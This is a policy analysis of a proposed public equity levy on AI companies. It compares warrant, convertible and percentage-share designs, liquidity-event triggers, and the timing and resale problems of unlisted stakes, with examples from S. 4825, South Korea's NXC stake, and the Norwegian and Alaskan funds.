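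This version is easier on private owners, who give up nothing unless the company gains value. But the fund shares only in growth after the levy, so it forgoes the 5% of the company's existing value that the levy was meant to collect. If the fixed price came from an inflated funding round, the fund could get very little even from a company that did fairly well.

If the warrant's price were one cent, it would work almost exactly like taking 52.6 million shares now. The fund would get about $12 billion or $1.6 billion, and would have no votes until it used the warrant.

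A convertible would combine the debt with a right to shares. The company would owe $5 billion at 5% interest, and at the listing the fund could choose between repayment and shares priced at $100 each. After three years the debt would be $5.8 billion, enough for 57.9 million shares. These would be worth $13.3 billion in the $300 billion listing. In the $40 billion listing the fund would ask for its $5.8 billion.

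Private owners would therefore lose heavily whether the company gained or lost value, because they would share the gain with the fund or guarantee it against the loss. Calling this a 5% levy would be misleading. The fund's claim could be worth more than 5% of the company and could not fall below $5 billion while the company was solvent, so it would be worth more than $5 billion from the start. A legislature could make the levy fairer by starting with a smaller debt, but it would need an appraiser to work out how much smaller.

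### What counts as a liquidity event

A company could try to avoid paying by giving its owners cash in a way the statute does not mention. The statute therefore needs a broad definition of a liquidity event and a rule for settling the claim in each kind of event. The rules in this table assume the fund has a claim to 5% of the company.

| Event | What the fund should receive |
|---|---|
| IPO | 5% of the shares, counted just before the company sells new ones |
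| Direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without a sale of new ones | 5% of the shares |
| Takeover for cash | 5% of what the buyer pays shareholders |
| Merger with a listed company | 5% of the listed shares that the owners receive |
| Merger with another unlisted company | A continuing claim on the merged company |
| Large tender offer | Part of its claim, in proportion to the shares sold |

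Wyden's bill applies the deferral charge when an asset that is hard to trade is "converted to, or exchanged for" one that trades easily. This clearly covers preferred stock that becomes listed common stock in an IPO, but it is less clear whether it covers a founder's common share, which may remain the same share and start trading. To close this gap, a levy law should name the first day of trading as the trigger. That would also cover companies that reach an exchange by merging with a listed company, as WeWork did in 2021.

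A merger between unlisted companies should not trigger payment, because it provides no market price and often no cash. When SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, xAI made up a fifth of the combined valuation, so a fund's 5% claim on xAI would have become a 1% claim on the combined company. The fund should receive the same exchange rate as xAI's other owners, but this protects it only if those owners bargained properly. An independent appraiser should review the rate when one person controls both sides, as Elon Musk did in that deal.

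Tender offers can let founders and staff take out billions of dollars while the company stays private for years. Suppose the example company is worth $200 billion and its owners sell a tenth of their shares. The fund's claim is worth $10 billion, so it should collect $1 billion, perhaps by receiving shares worth that much and selling them in the same offer. Its claim on the remaining 90% would continue. This follows California's approach of taking 5% of each withdrawal.

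The law would need a minimum sale size, such as 5% of the company's shares over two years, so that a small sale by former employees did not trigger a payment. Counting sales over two years would stop a company from staying under the minimum by splitting one large offer into several small ones. The law should also count any funding round in which the cash goes to existing owners instead of the company, whatever the company calls it.

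Trading on private marketplaces is harder to classify. Both Wyden's bill and the California measure treat an asset as easily tradable if an online platform regularly matches its buyers and sellers. Under that rule, a few trades the company had not arranged could make the whole claim due. A company could also avoid the trigger by refusing to approve transfers. It would be safer to ignore these trades unless they reached the same minimum size as a tender offer.

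Some companies may never list or find a buyer. Wyden's bill treats death as a sale and California's accounts required an estate to settle, but a company can outlive its founders. A final date, perhaps ten years after the levy, would force settlement instead. If the fund had a percentage claim, the company could issue the shares on that date without a valuation. If the fund held a $5 billion debt at 5% interest, the company would owe $8.1 billion after ten years and might struggle to pay it in cash if it were still unlisted. A warrant that expired on the final date would give the company a reason to postpone its IPO until after that date.

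### Protecting the claim until the event

The law must first specify how later funding rounds affect the fund. It can entitle the fund to a percentage of the company at the listing, as in the $15 billion example, or to a fixed number of shares, as in the $12 billion one. If the number of shares is fixed, the law must adjust it for stock splits, since Anthropic's ten-for-one split would otherwise have cut the fund's claim by 90%. It must also protect the fund from dilution if the company sells cheap shares to friendly investors.

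In a $40 billion takeover, preferred investors could take the whole price and leave a claim on common stock worthless. A claim to 5% of everything paid to shareholders would still bring in $2 billion.

Owners could also take money out of the company before it listed. If the company paid a $20 billion dividend a month before its IPO, the listing value would fall by about $20 billion and a 5% claim would be worth $1 billion less. California would have collected 5% of the dividend. Under Wyden's bill, dividends above 125% of the average for the previous three years generally count as a sale. For a developer that has never paid a dividend, the average is zero, so almost any dividend would count. Either rule could work for a levy if it also covered buybacks.

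If the company fails, the amount the fund recovers depends on where its claim ranks. Suppose the company has $12 billion left, owes noteholders $10 billion and owes the fund $5.8 billion. If the fund ranks first, it is paid in full and the noteholders lose $3.8 billion. If the two rank equally, the fund gets $4.4 billion. If the fund ranks behind the noteholders, it gets $2 billion. A fund with a percentage claim would rank with the shareholders. There would be no levy debt, so $2 billion would be left after the notes were repaid, and the fund would receive $100 million.

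Giving the levy debt a high rank among a developer's debts would protect the public but make lenders charge more, and AI developers borrow heavily to pay for chips and data centres. Lenders would also want to know the rank before they lent, so the statute should state it. Under Wyden's bill, if taxpayers who are paying their first tax bill in instalments file for bankruptcy, the rest becomes due the day before, so the government can claim the whole amount at once. A levy debt would need the same clause, but that clause would not determine the debt's rank.

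Under any of these arrangements, the fund would normally have no votes before the listing, so a legislature that wanted influence sooner would have to add a board seat or a veto as a separate term of the levy.

Even a fund that wants no influence needs some rights, or it could learn about a damaging deal years after it happened. Galle and colleagues leave out minority shareholders' protections to keep the government from interfering in businesses. The contract could instead give the fund yearly audited financial statements, notice of any large payment to owners and the right to sue if the company moves assets beyond the reach of its claim. California's accounts required yearly reports, and failing to file them was a breach of contract.

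## Whether to levy at once or wait for a listing

A deferred levy could make the public fund wait years for its shares. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the fund would gain by owning them sooner and on how owners and investors would behave in the meantime.

### The case for levying at once

AI companies may gain much of their value before they list, and a fund that already owned shares would gain with them. This is a good argument against a levy fixed in dollars but a weak one against a percentage collected at the listing, because the company's value at listing includes its earlier growth. In the $300 billion listing described above, the fund got $12 billion from shares taken three years earlier and $15 billion from 5% taken at the listing.

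The early shares are safer, however. The fund collects the $15 billion only if the company lists and later governments keep the levy unchanged. If the chance of both is below 80%, taking shares now brings in more on average.

OpenAI's delays show how little control the public would have over the date if its fund waited for a listing. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reported that the company was putting safety first.

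Waiting also gives wealthy owners more time to fight the levy. Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026), published on the day Anthropic listed, quotes a campaigner saying that AI money would now have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable". The heavy spending against California's wealth tax makes this a reasonable fear, although owners can also raise cash for politics by selling shares privately.

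Bearer-Friend and Polcz care about votes as well as money. In *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write that private shareholders feel little obligation to deal with the harms of AI. They argue elsewhere that public directors could block damaging decisions and press for better ones.

Developers make some important decisions before they list. OpenAI removed its profit cap in 2025, and Anthropic gave its founders a control share while preparing for its IPO. A fund with half the votes might have stopped either change, but one with 5% could only have objected. An early levy therefore gives the public real influence only if the stake is large or the law adds a board seat or a veto.

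The professors' original article also criticises the delay in income tax, which companies do not owe while they are making losses. Waiting for a listing usually delays the levy less than waiting for profits would.

### The case for waiting

The fund can collect a percentage levy before a listing, though a listing would supply a market price and make the fund's shares easier to sell. A more serious reason to wait is that a levy could disrupt a company that still depends on private investors.

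OpenAI is in that position now. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its targets to at most $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

A small levy would change the terms of that round only slightly. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion buys 1.6% of the company. Investors who knew a 5% levy would follow would ask for about 1.7%, or 3.2% if the levy were 50%.

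Uncertainty about the rate could be worse than either levying at once or waiting for a listing, because investors might hold back until Congress decided. Congress therefore has a reason to settle the law quickly, but the government can still collect the equity early. Investors can price in the levy once they know the percentage, the share class and the votes attached.

The American Action Forum objects that public directors would pursue political goals, and that other directors might go along with them for fear of retaliation. It also expects suppliers to compete for the government's favour instead of offering the best product. These objections apply to both listed and unlisted companies, so waiting for a listing would only postpone the problem. Taking non-voting shares would remove much of it.

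Waiting would also keep the fund from owning companies that fail before they list. The British magazine Prospect warns that the state might acquire part of "wildly expensive businesses that are spending billions to collect millions". But the fund would have paid nothing for those shares, so the public would lose cash only if the fund had borrowed against them.

A listing can expose the public to losses in other ways. The writers Naomi Klein and Ilana Glazer warned that the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs could put workers' retirement savings at risk, according to Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein and Illana Glaser Have a Message* (2026). The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) adds that people bear the risks of an AI downturn even if they own no AI shares.

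The U.S. Senate text forbids using the fund to save a failing AI company, but Congress could still spend other public money on a rescue. It would have more reason to do so if the public owned half of the company.

### Whether a charge at listing keeps companies private

American companies were listing less often long before anyone proposed this levy. *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?* (Gao, Ritter and Zhu, 2013) counts an average of 310 IPOs a year from 1980 to 2000 and 99 a year from 2001 to 2012. It argues that many small companies now do better by selling themselves to a larger company than by listing.

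In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020) emphasise a 1996 law that made it easier to sell private shares across state lines. Start-ups could then grow very large on private money, and founders used their stronger bargaining position to stay private longer. Neither study measures the effect of a charge at listing, but both show that companies have practical alternatives to an IPO.

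Research on capital gains tax shows how people respond when selling triggers a tax. Agersnap and Zidar (2021), in *The Tax Elasticity of Capital Gains and Revenue-Maximizing Rates*, studied changes in American states' tax rates. Their results imply that raising a rate by a tenth, for example from 20% to 22%, reduces the gains people realise by 3% to 5% over ten years, so the higher rate still raises more money.

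The comparison with a levy is loose. Founders can list a company without selling any of their own shares, so a listing doesn't necessarily trigger their capital gains tax. A deferred levy set as a percentage of equity also grows with the company, so owners gain nothing extra by delaying it. But a few people decide when a company lists, and a single decision by them could spare all its owners the levy.

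If a law charged 5% at a listing and nothing otherwise, owners would gain from listing only if it made the company worth at least 5.3% more. With a 50% charge, the company's value would have to double.

A 5% levy on Anthropic just before its IPO would have taken shares worth about $68 billion at the IPO price. The company raised about $118 billion from the offering and the suppliers' purchases, so its existing owners would have given up 58 cents for every dollar raised. A private round would have triggered no levy.

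Anthropic could have postponed the IPO for a while because it still held most of the money it had raised. However, Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A company with bills that large will probably need public investors eventually, while one with modest computing costs might stay private indefinitely.

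The law can remove most of this incentive by also charging companies that are sold, and by collecting from the rest on a final date. Owners who refused to list would then save nothing unless a later government repealed the levy. If they think waiting a year gives them a 20% chance of repeal, the wait is worth 1% of the company under a 5% levy and 10% under a 50% levy. Deferring a large levy is therefore much riskier than deferring a small one.

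### Whether an early levy deters investors

A levy harms investors most if it comes as a surprise. Suppose an investor buys $1 billion of shares in the example company at $100 each. If an unexpected 5% levy follows, each share falls to $95 and the investor loses $50 million. If the investor had known about the levy, they would have offered about $95 a share, and the earlier owners would have borne the cost.

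In *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) study a similar shift of costs onto founders. They collected data on about 96,000 American start-ups and 180,000 founders from 1987 to 2021, then simulated a change from taxing founders' gains when a company is sold or listed to taxing those gains as the company's value rises. In their model, investors still get the return they require and company valuations stay the same, so founders bear the cost of the change.

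Founders owned 25% less of their companies at the end, on average, because they had sold shares to pay the earlier tax. Their average payoff fell by 15%. But when the government fully refunded tax after a fall in value, the proportion of founders who received anything rose from 16% to 47%, because they had in effect cashed out part of their gains before their companies failed.

An equity levy would dilute founders without giving them refunds, which makes it closer to the 2% yearly wealth tax that Azevedo and colleagues also simulated. That tax diluted founders about as much as the earlier tax on gains but gave them no insurance. A single 5% levy would take much less. The main simulation holds company values and investment fixed, so it cannot show how many investors a levy would drive away.

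This evidence is more useful for judging whether people would still start companies. Founders' average payoff is equivalent to about $460,000 a year after tax. A person who cared only about the average would give up that much salary for the chance of success. Someone moderately averse to risk would give up only $60,000, because 84% of founders receive nothing.

If a levy reduced every payoff by 5%, the $460,000 would fall to $437,000, and at 50% it would fall to $230,000. A revenue threshold would spare most start-ups, but it would do less to preserve the incentive, because the top 2% of founders collect 80% of the total value and their companies are the most likely to exceed the threshold.

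A surprise levy cannot discourage investments already made, but it may lead investors to expect another. Suppose they see a 10% chance each year of a further 5% levy. That costs them 0.5% a year on average, so they might require a return of 12.5% instead of 12%. In the cash flow formula used earlier for Anthropic, this would reduce the company's value by about 7%, more than the first levy did.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz would let the government apply the tax retroactively to prevent avoidance. This would stop companies from restructuring before the law took effect, but applying the tax several years back would make investors more afraid of further surprises. Congress could limit that fear by applying it back only to the day the bill was published, since anyone investing after that could have read the terms.

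### What a pending levy does to an IPO

Anthropic went public while a levy was under discussion. On the day Anthropic filed confidentially to list, Sanders proposed taking half of the largest AI companies' shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Investors still paid 41% more per share in the IPO than in the May funding round.

This is weak evidence that investors would tolerate a levy. The bill was unlikely to pass, so they may have ignored it. Even a 10% chance of a 50% levy should have lowered the price by only about 5%, which would be hard to detect in shares that moved much more within days.

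Companies must disclose important risks when they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The risks listed included "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

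Investors cannot price a levy from a general warning like that. If a bill were close to passing, they would need to know the percentage, the number of new shares, the fund's voting rights and whether the levy counted the shares sold in the IPO.

Suppose the example company wants to raise $10 billion in its IPO, and investors see a 20% chance that Congress will soon impose a 50% levy. The company could sell 100 million shares at $100 if there were no such risk, but because of it investors would pay only about $89, and the company would have to sell 112 million. Each share would then be worth about $99 if Congress rejected the levy, an 11% gain for the buyers, or about $49 if Congress imposed it, a 44% loss. Some companies would rather wait for the vote than sell shares on those terms.

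A levy that covered only later listings would have the opposite effect, pushing companies to list before it began. Axios estimated that Anthropic could go public about 11 weeks after its confidential filing if it moved as fast as SpaceX. A law that took effect after 90 days would therefore give a company that had already filed just enough time to list and avoid the levy. OpenAI has filed and says this leaves it free to list sooner than planned, according to EconoTimes' *Klein and Glazer Urge Wealth Taxes and a Block on AI IPOs* (2026). S. 4825 avoids the problem because it treats listed and unlisted companies alike.

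Congress could also stop a rush by blocking the IPOs. In October, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) called for a delay for a different reason, arguing that companies should not warn of a catastrophe and then sell shares to the public before any authority can assess the danger or stop deployment. A ban would give Congress time to pass a levy, but the companies would have to keep relying on private investors and their staff would find it harder to sell shares.

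### Covering companies that have already listed

Anthropic listed five weeks after that article appeared, so a levy on future IPOs would not cover it. At the early December share price, a 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth roughly $80 billion to $110 billion, depending on which promised shares count. The levy would also not cover SpaceX, Google and Meta, and would give OpenAI good reason to complain that it alone had to pay.

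The law could instead charge every company that had a large enough AI business on a set date. Listed companies would issue shares to the fund within, say, 90 days. Unlisted ones could do the same, or promise the fund the same number of shares and deliver them at a listing, a sale or a final date. If unlisted companies instead owed a full 5% at the listing, funding rounds in the meantime would not shrink the fund's stake in them, whereas later share sales would shrink its stake in Anthropic. The deferred levy would then cost unlisted companies more.

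A levy on Anthropic now would also fall on people who bought shares in its IPO. They and the suppliers bought about 1.4 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company, so they would bear about a tenth of the cost if they still held them. Earlier owners would bear most of the rest. The public would bear more as those owners sold their shares, so Congress has a reason to act soon.

### Combining an early stake with a later one

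A legislature could take 2% now and another 3% at the listing. The table applies this to the $300 billion example, in which funding rounds reduce any early stake by a fifth. It assumes that a later repeal cancels only shares the fund has not yet received.

| Levy | Law survives until listing | Congress repeals it first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% now | $12bn | $12bn |
| 5% at listing | $15bn | Nothing |
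| 2% now, then 3% | $13.7bn | $4.8bn |

The small early stake would give the fund something even if the law changed. It could also give the fund access to the company's accounts, so it could watch for attempts to weaken the second payment. But investors would have to plan for two dilutions, and might suspect that Congress would raise the second percentage once the company became more valuable.

Another option is to let the company choose between 5% now and 7% at its listing. The early 5% would shrink to 4% by then, so owners who were sure they would have to pay would choose it. They would expect to give up less by waiting only if they thought the chance of ever paying the 7% was below 57%. Companies that expected to avoid listing or hoped for repeal would therefore be the most likely to defer. A final date would stop them from avoiding the levy by staying private, but they could still lobby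 for repeal.

A levy paid in shares uses no cash, so a company seldom needs a choice between paying at once and waiting for a listing. If lawmakers mainly worry about disrupting the company's fundraising, they could take the full 5% now and suspend the shares' voting rights until the listing. The fund would own the shares from the start, and private investors would not have to deal with a new voting shareholder. This would not suit a government that wants early influence over how the company develops AI.

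### Whether an early stake protects the company from regulation

Prospect suggests that Altman may see giving away 5% of OpenAI as a bargain if it protects the company from rules that would slow it down or encourages the government to ban Chinese competitors.

The gift would pay for itself if it made the company 5.3% more valuable, which is about $66 billion at OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion. Giving the shares before the IPO would help, because investors would probably pay more for a company they expected the government to treat favorably.

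Prospect cites Norway, which still issues licences for Arctic drilling, as a state reluctant to restrict the industry behind its wealth fund. This does not show that the fund caused the leniency. Norway also taxes oil companies, and many Norwegians work in oil, so the state would have reasons to protect the industry without a fund.

The US government already gains from AI companies' success through the corporate income tax, but owning shares would increase its financial interest in that success. If a safety rule reduced a company's value by $100 billion, a fund with 5% would lose $5 billion and a fund with 50% would lose $50 billion. On this measure, the Sanders bill would create a larger conflict of interest than OpenAI's offer.

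Bearer-Friend and Polcz object mainly to the bargaining. Their *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* calls the voluntary approach a mistake, and elsewhere they describe it as companies bribing Trump to stall regulation. They expect a private deal to produce a nonvoting stake that a later administration could undo, and argue that the public might never learn what the company received in return.

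S. 4825 would remove the bargaining and limit conflicts of interest among the commissioners who would run the fund. They could not own shares in the AI companies the fund covers, or work for any of those companies within five years of leaving, and they would have to publish their votes at least quarterly. But these rules would not apply to members of Congress, who would write AI regulations and also decide how to spend the fund's payouts. Congress could reduce the danger by passing safety rules before it takes any shares, since weakening those rules later to protect the fund's value would require a public vote.

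## Holding shares that cannot readily be sold, and selling them

A public fund that owns shares in an unlisted company faces the same limits as the company's other shareholders. They often need permission to sell, and they usually receive no dividends while they wait.

### Limits on selling

Many unlisted companies have bylaws that make a sale of shares void unless the board approves it. A board may refuse because it wants to keep out competitors, or because it would rather have a few large shareholders than thousands of small ones.

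Even when the board agrees, the company or its main investors often hold a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares at the price an outsider has offered. Suppose the fund has 52.6 million shares in the example company and finds a buyer at $80 each, or $4.2 billion. The existing investors then have perhaps 30 days to match the offer. They know the company well, so they will match it if the shares are worth $100 and let the outsider overpay if the shares are worth $60. An outsider who understands this will bid less or not investigate the company at all.

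The fund might also have to sell when it doesn't want to. Under a drag-along clause, once the board and a set majority of shareholders accept a takeover, everyone else must sell on the same terms. If they accepted $60 billion for the example company, a fund with 5% of every class would get $3 billion, even if its managers expected a $200 billion sale a few years later.

A buyer of a $4 billion stake will want to see the company's accounts. The fund may not have them, or may have promised to keep them confidential.

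Dividends are unlikely to make up for the wait to sell. Most companies going public plan to reinvest their earnings and have never paid a dividend on their common stock, according to *Dividend Policy*, a guide from the American law firm Cooley. Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on Anthropic's prospectus "There Will Be No Dividends".

### What a law could override

Most large American start-ups are incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware law, limits on resale in a company's charter or bylaws generally bind any shares it issues afterwards, including those issued to a public fund. A separate contract between investors binds only the people who sign it. Rights of first refusal and drag-along clauses are often in such contracts, so a fund that did not sign might not be bound by them.

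S. 4825 would override a company's charter and bylaws when it issues shares to the fund, and when the fund's directors pursue goals that conflict with their usual duties. The bill does not mention later sales by the fund, so the company's board could still refuse to approve one. Congress could extend the override to those sales.

| Limit | What a levy law could do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Company's consent | Let the fund sell to anyone except competitors and buyers who threaten national security | Company has less say over its shareholders |
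| Right of first refusal | Cancel it for the fund's shares, or shorten it to ten days | Other investors lose a right they negotiated |
| Drag-along clause | Exempt the fund, or guarantee it the best price paid for each class | An exempt fund could hold up a takeover |
| Scarce information | Let the fund show accounts to serious buyers who promise confidentiality | More people see the company's secrets |
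| No dividends | Require a yearly payment | Company has less cash for research and chips |

Cancelling the consent rule and the right of first refusal would help the fund most and do the company little harm. A drag-along clause with a price guarantee is reasonable for a fund with a 5% stake, because one small shareholder should not be able to block a sale that everyone else wants.

However, no law can guarantee that someone will want to buy the shares. Giving them to citizens instead, for example through Trump Accounts, would also be difficult. A sizable American company must publish regular financial reports once 2,000 investors, or 500 who do not meet wealth or expertise tests, directly own a class of its stock. Giving shares to millions of people would therefore force the company to publish these reports before it had listed, unless a trust held the shares for them.

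### The payout under S. 4825

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people.

The estimate does not include a list of companies, but a fund worth $7 trillion would need to own half of companies worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined headline valuation of about $1.8 trillion when Sanders introduced the bill, so half of them would have been worth about $900 billion, or 13% of the fund. Now that Anthropic has listed, OpenAI is the only very large developer still privately held. Half of it would be worth $426 billion at its March valuation, or 6% of the fund.

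Most of the fund would therefore consist of listed companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the bill would also apply to Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX, because it covers data centres and computing hardware. But the unlisted portion could be much larger at first, since the bill would make companies such as Amazon separate their AI businesses and would not require the resulting companies to list.

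The word "dividend" causes some confusion about where the $350 billion would come from. In the U.S. Senate summary of the bill, it means the fund's payment to the Treasury, which is 5% of the fund's value whether or not the fund has received any cash. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that this money would come from the dividends that companies pay to their shareholders.

Companies pay dividends to all their shareholders, so a fund that owns half of a company receives half of its dividends. The companies would have to pay $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. The table compares the dividends needed with the money available. It values Anthropic at the IPO price, counting only the 13.4 billion shares outstanding.

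| | Whole value | Payout based on the fund's half | Total dividends needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.11tn | $28bn | $56bn | Cash flow of $3.9bn in first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | $852bn | $21bn | $43bn | Projected loss of $14bn for 2026 |
| All companies in the estimate | $14tn | $350bn | $700bn | About $40bn in dividends from Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia in 2025 |

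Anthropic would have to pay $56 billion in cash, about seven times the annualized cash it generated in the first half of the year. That is also about four-fifths of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, based on the $17.0 billion Rijo reports for that quarter. Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing capacity.

The large listed companies are much more profitable, but they pay out little of their profit as dividends, and Amazon pays none. If the fund had received half of the roughly $40 billion that the other four paid in 2025, it could have given each American about $60. That is an overestimate, because it includes profits from advertising, office software and other businesses that the bill would leave out.

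Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not profitable. When a reporter asked what would happen if that continued, he said "We will see what happens" and added that Americans could not lose money on stock they had not bought (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). His answer addresses losses, but Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, raises the harder question of how the government would earn income from its stakes. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years at Tufts University, adds that falling share prices are a risk in any new technology.

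### Whether the fund would have to sell its shares

Avi-Yonah argues that without dividends, the government could raise money only by selling shares. Each sale would reduce its stake in the company, so it might eventually have no revenue left.

Under S. 4825, no payout shall require a sale of shares. This stops Congress from forcing a sale through a payout, but does not clearly stop the commission that manages the fund from choosing to sell. Roll Call reads the provision more broadly, to mean that the fund could not sell its shares. However, the bill sends any "gain" from the shares to the fund, which suggests that its drafters expected some sales.

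Suppose the fund starts with half of every company and sells 5% of its remaining shares each year to finance the payout. The table leaves out new shares, dividends and running costs.

| Years of sales | Fund's stake | Yearly payout if share prices stay flat | Yearly payout if they rise 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $350bn | $350bn |
| 10 | 30% | $210bn | $452bn |
| 20 | 18% | $125bn | $585bn |

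Avi-Yonah is right about the fund's percentage stake, which would fall below half in the first year and keep falling. But the revenue would never run out, because each year the fund would sell only a fraction of its remaining shares. If share prices rose by more than about 5.3% a year, the payouts would grow. So the objection is most damaging for people who want the fund to keep its votes.

The fund would find it particularly hard to sell its unlisted shares. To sell five per cent of a half stake in OpenAI each year, it would have to find buyers for $21 billion of stock, more than the $20 billion that OpenAI is now trying to raise. The fund would compete with the company for the same investors every year and would probably have to accept a lower price.

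A simple way to avoid selling shares is to pay citizens only the dividends the fund receives. The bill allows this because it permits but does not require Congress to spend up to 5%. A payment of $60 a year would disappoint people who expected $1,000, but it could grow if the companies became profitable and started to pay dividends.

The fund could also borrow, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest. If it borrowed $350 billion at the end of each year at 5% interest, it would owe $4.4 trillion after ten years. If the fund was still worth $7 trillion, it could repay this by selling 63% of its shares, but if AI shares had halved in value, its debt would exceed the value of its holdings. Lenders would also want the right to seize and sell the shares if the fund defaulted, and they would lend much less against unlisted stock that they could not readily sell. The Treasury could borrow more cheaply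 on its own credit, but the payments would then be ordinary deficit spending that the government hoped to recover later from the shares.

Another option is to force companies to pay dividends. Avi-Yonah thinks a golden share could give the government that power, although this would fit poorly with Bearer-Friend and Polcz's plan to rely on ordinary shareholder rights. Forced dividends are also a wasteful way to raise money from a small stake. Suppose the fund wanted $250 million from the example company, or 5% of the value of its $5 billion holding. Because the fund owns only 5% of the shares, the company would have to pay out $5 billion in total. A company that was losing money would have to raise that sum from new investors and pay 95% of it to the other existing shareholders.

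The most practical answer is for the fund to hold both listed and unlisted shares. If $426 billion of a $7 trillion fund were unlisted, the fund could raise the entire $350 billion by selling about 5.3% of its listed shares, and keep its OpenAI stake until the IPO. That would not work for a fund that held little besides OpenAI. If a small levy covers only unlisted developers, the government should therefore promise no regular payments until the fund has sold some shares and bought assets that pay an income.

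### South Korea's stake in NXC

South Korea has spent years trying to sell a large unlisted stake that it received as tax. Kim Jung-ju, who founded the video game company Nexon, died in February 2022, and his family owed about 6 trillion won in inheritance tax. Most of his wealth was in NXC, an unlisted holding company that owns nearly half of Nexon. In 2023 the family paid most of the tax with 852,190 NXC shares, a 29.3% stake valued at 4.7 trillion won (about $3.6 billion), which made the state NXC's second-largest shareholder.

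The agency that sells state property put the whole stake up for auction twice in December 2023, with a minimum price of about 4.7 trillion won, but nobody bid.

The stake was unattractive at that price because it was very large but gave its owner no control. The family still owned about 70% of NXC and could decide alone whether to pay dividends or list the company. Anyone who wanted to invest in Nexon could instead buy its shares on the Tokyo stock exchange and sell them the next day.

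The valuation also made the shares harder to sell. South Korean inheritance tax law adds 20% to the value of shares owned by a company's largest shareholder, because control usually has value. That may have been fair to Kim's estate, which had control, but the state was trying to sell a minority stake. Without the extra 20%, the price would have been about 3.9 trillion won, and a buyer might still have wanted a further discount because the shares were so hard to resell.

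The government then hired a bank to find a buyer and counted on money from the sale in its 2025 budget, but it found no buyer that year. Its stake had meanwhile risen to about 30.6% because NXC bought back some of the family's shares in 2024. At the start of 2026, with the shares still unsold, the government announced plans for a sovereign wealth fund created partly from shares it had received as tax instead of cash. The NXC shares may therefore become a long-term investment. Schena includes South Korea among the countries planning funds focused on AI.

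An American fund with 5% of an unlisted developer would have a similar problem, because it too would own a minority stake without control. It could make a sale easier by offering small blocks instead of the whole stake, and by being willing to accept less than the shares' value when it received them. Selling at a discount would have looked like a loss for South Korea, which had a tax bill to recover, but a fund that received its shares through a percentage levy would have no set amount to recover. The law could also give the fund the right to join any sale by the founders or any buyback, on the same terms as other owners.

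### How Norway and Alaska treat unlisted shares

Norway's oil fund, worth about $2 trillion, can buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said that it intends to list. In 2023 the central bank, which manages the fund, asked for permission to invest in unlisted companies more widely. The government refused in 2024, partly because such investments are expensive to manage and hard for the public to follow.

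A stake in OpenAI would probably meet the Norwegian test, since OpenAI has filed for an IPO. A stake in a research company with no plans to list would not. But a company that plans to list may never do so. In 2012 the Norwegian fund invested about $300 million in the owner of Formula One, which was preparing for an IPO in Singapore. The IPO never happened, and Liberty Media, a listed American company, bought the business in 2017.

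Alaska's Permanent Fund, which Schena puts at $91 billion, takes more risk, with somewhat less than a fifth of its money in private equity (investments in unlisted companies). It makes most of these investments through outside managers, who spread the money across many companies and aim to sell each one within several years. At any time, some of the investments are returning cash while others are still tied up. A levy fund with a few huge stakes would have neither that spread nor a manager able to arrange a sale of the whole company.

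Alaska's payout rule is similar to the one in S. 4825, but the state may withdraw 5% of its fund's average value over five years, whereas S. 4825 uses a one-year average. This difference matters for unlisted shares. A longer average would have softened the effect of Anthropic's May funding round, which more than doubled its headline valuation in a day.

Alaska also keeps the fund's principal, which its constitution protects from spending, separate from an earnings reserve. The reserve receives dividends, interest and the profits on investments the fund has sold, but gains on unsold shares add nothing the state can spend. The fund's trustees have warned that the reserve could run short even while the fund as a whole is growing. S. 4825 has no such reserve, so Congress could authorise a payout based entirely on unrealised gains.

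Payments to Alaskans are also modest for a fund that began in 1976. The payment for 2026 is $1,200 a person, and the rest of the yearly withdrawal mainly supports the state budget. Norway limits its withdrawals to about 3% of its fund's value over time, which is what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. At that rate, a $7 trillion fund would pay out $210 billion a year, or about $610 for each American.

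### From an IPO to the first sale

An IPO removes most of the limits on selling, but not immediately. When the example company's preferred stock converts, a fund with 5% of every class would hold 52.6 million common shares instead of 31.6 million common and 21.1 million preferred. The rights of first refusal and drag-along clauses usually end at the same time.

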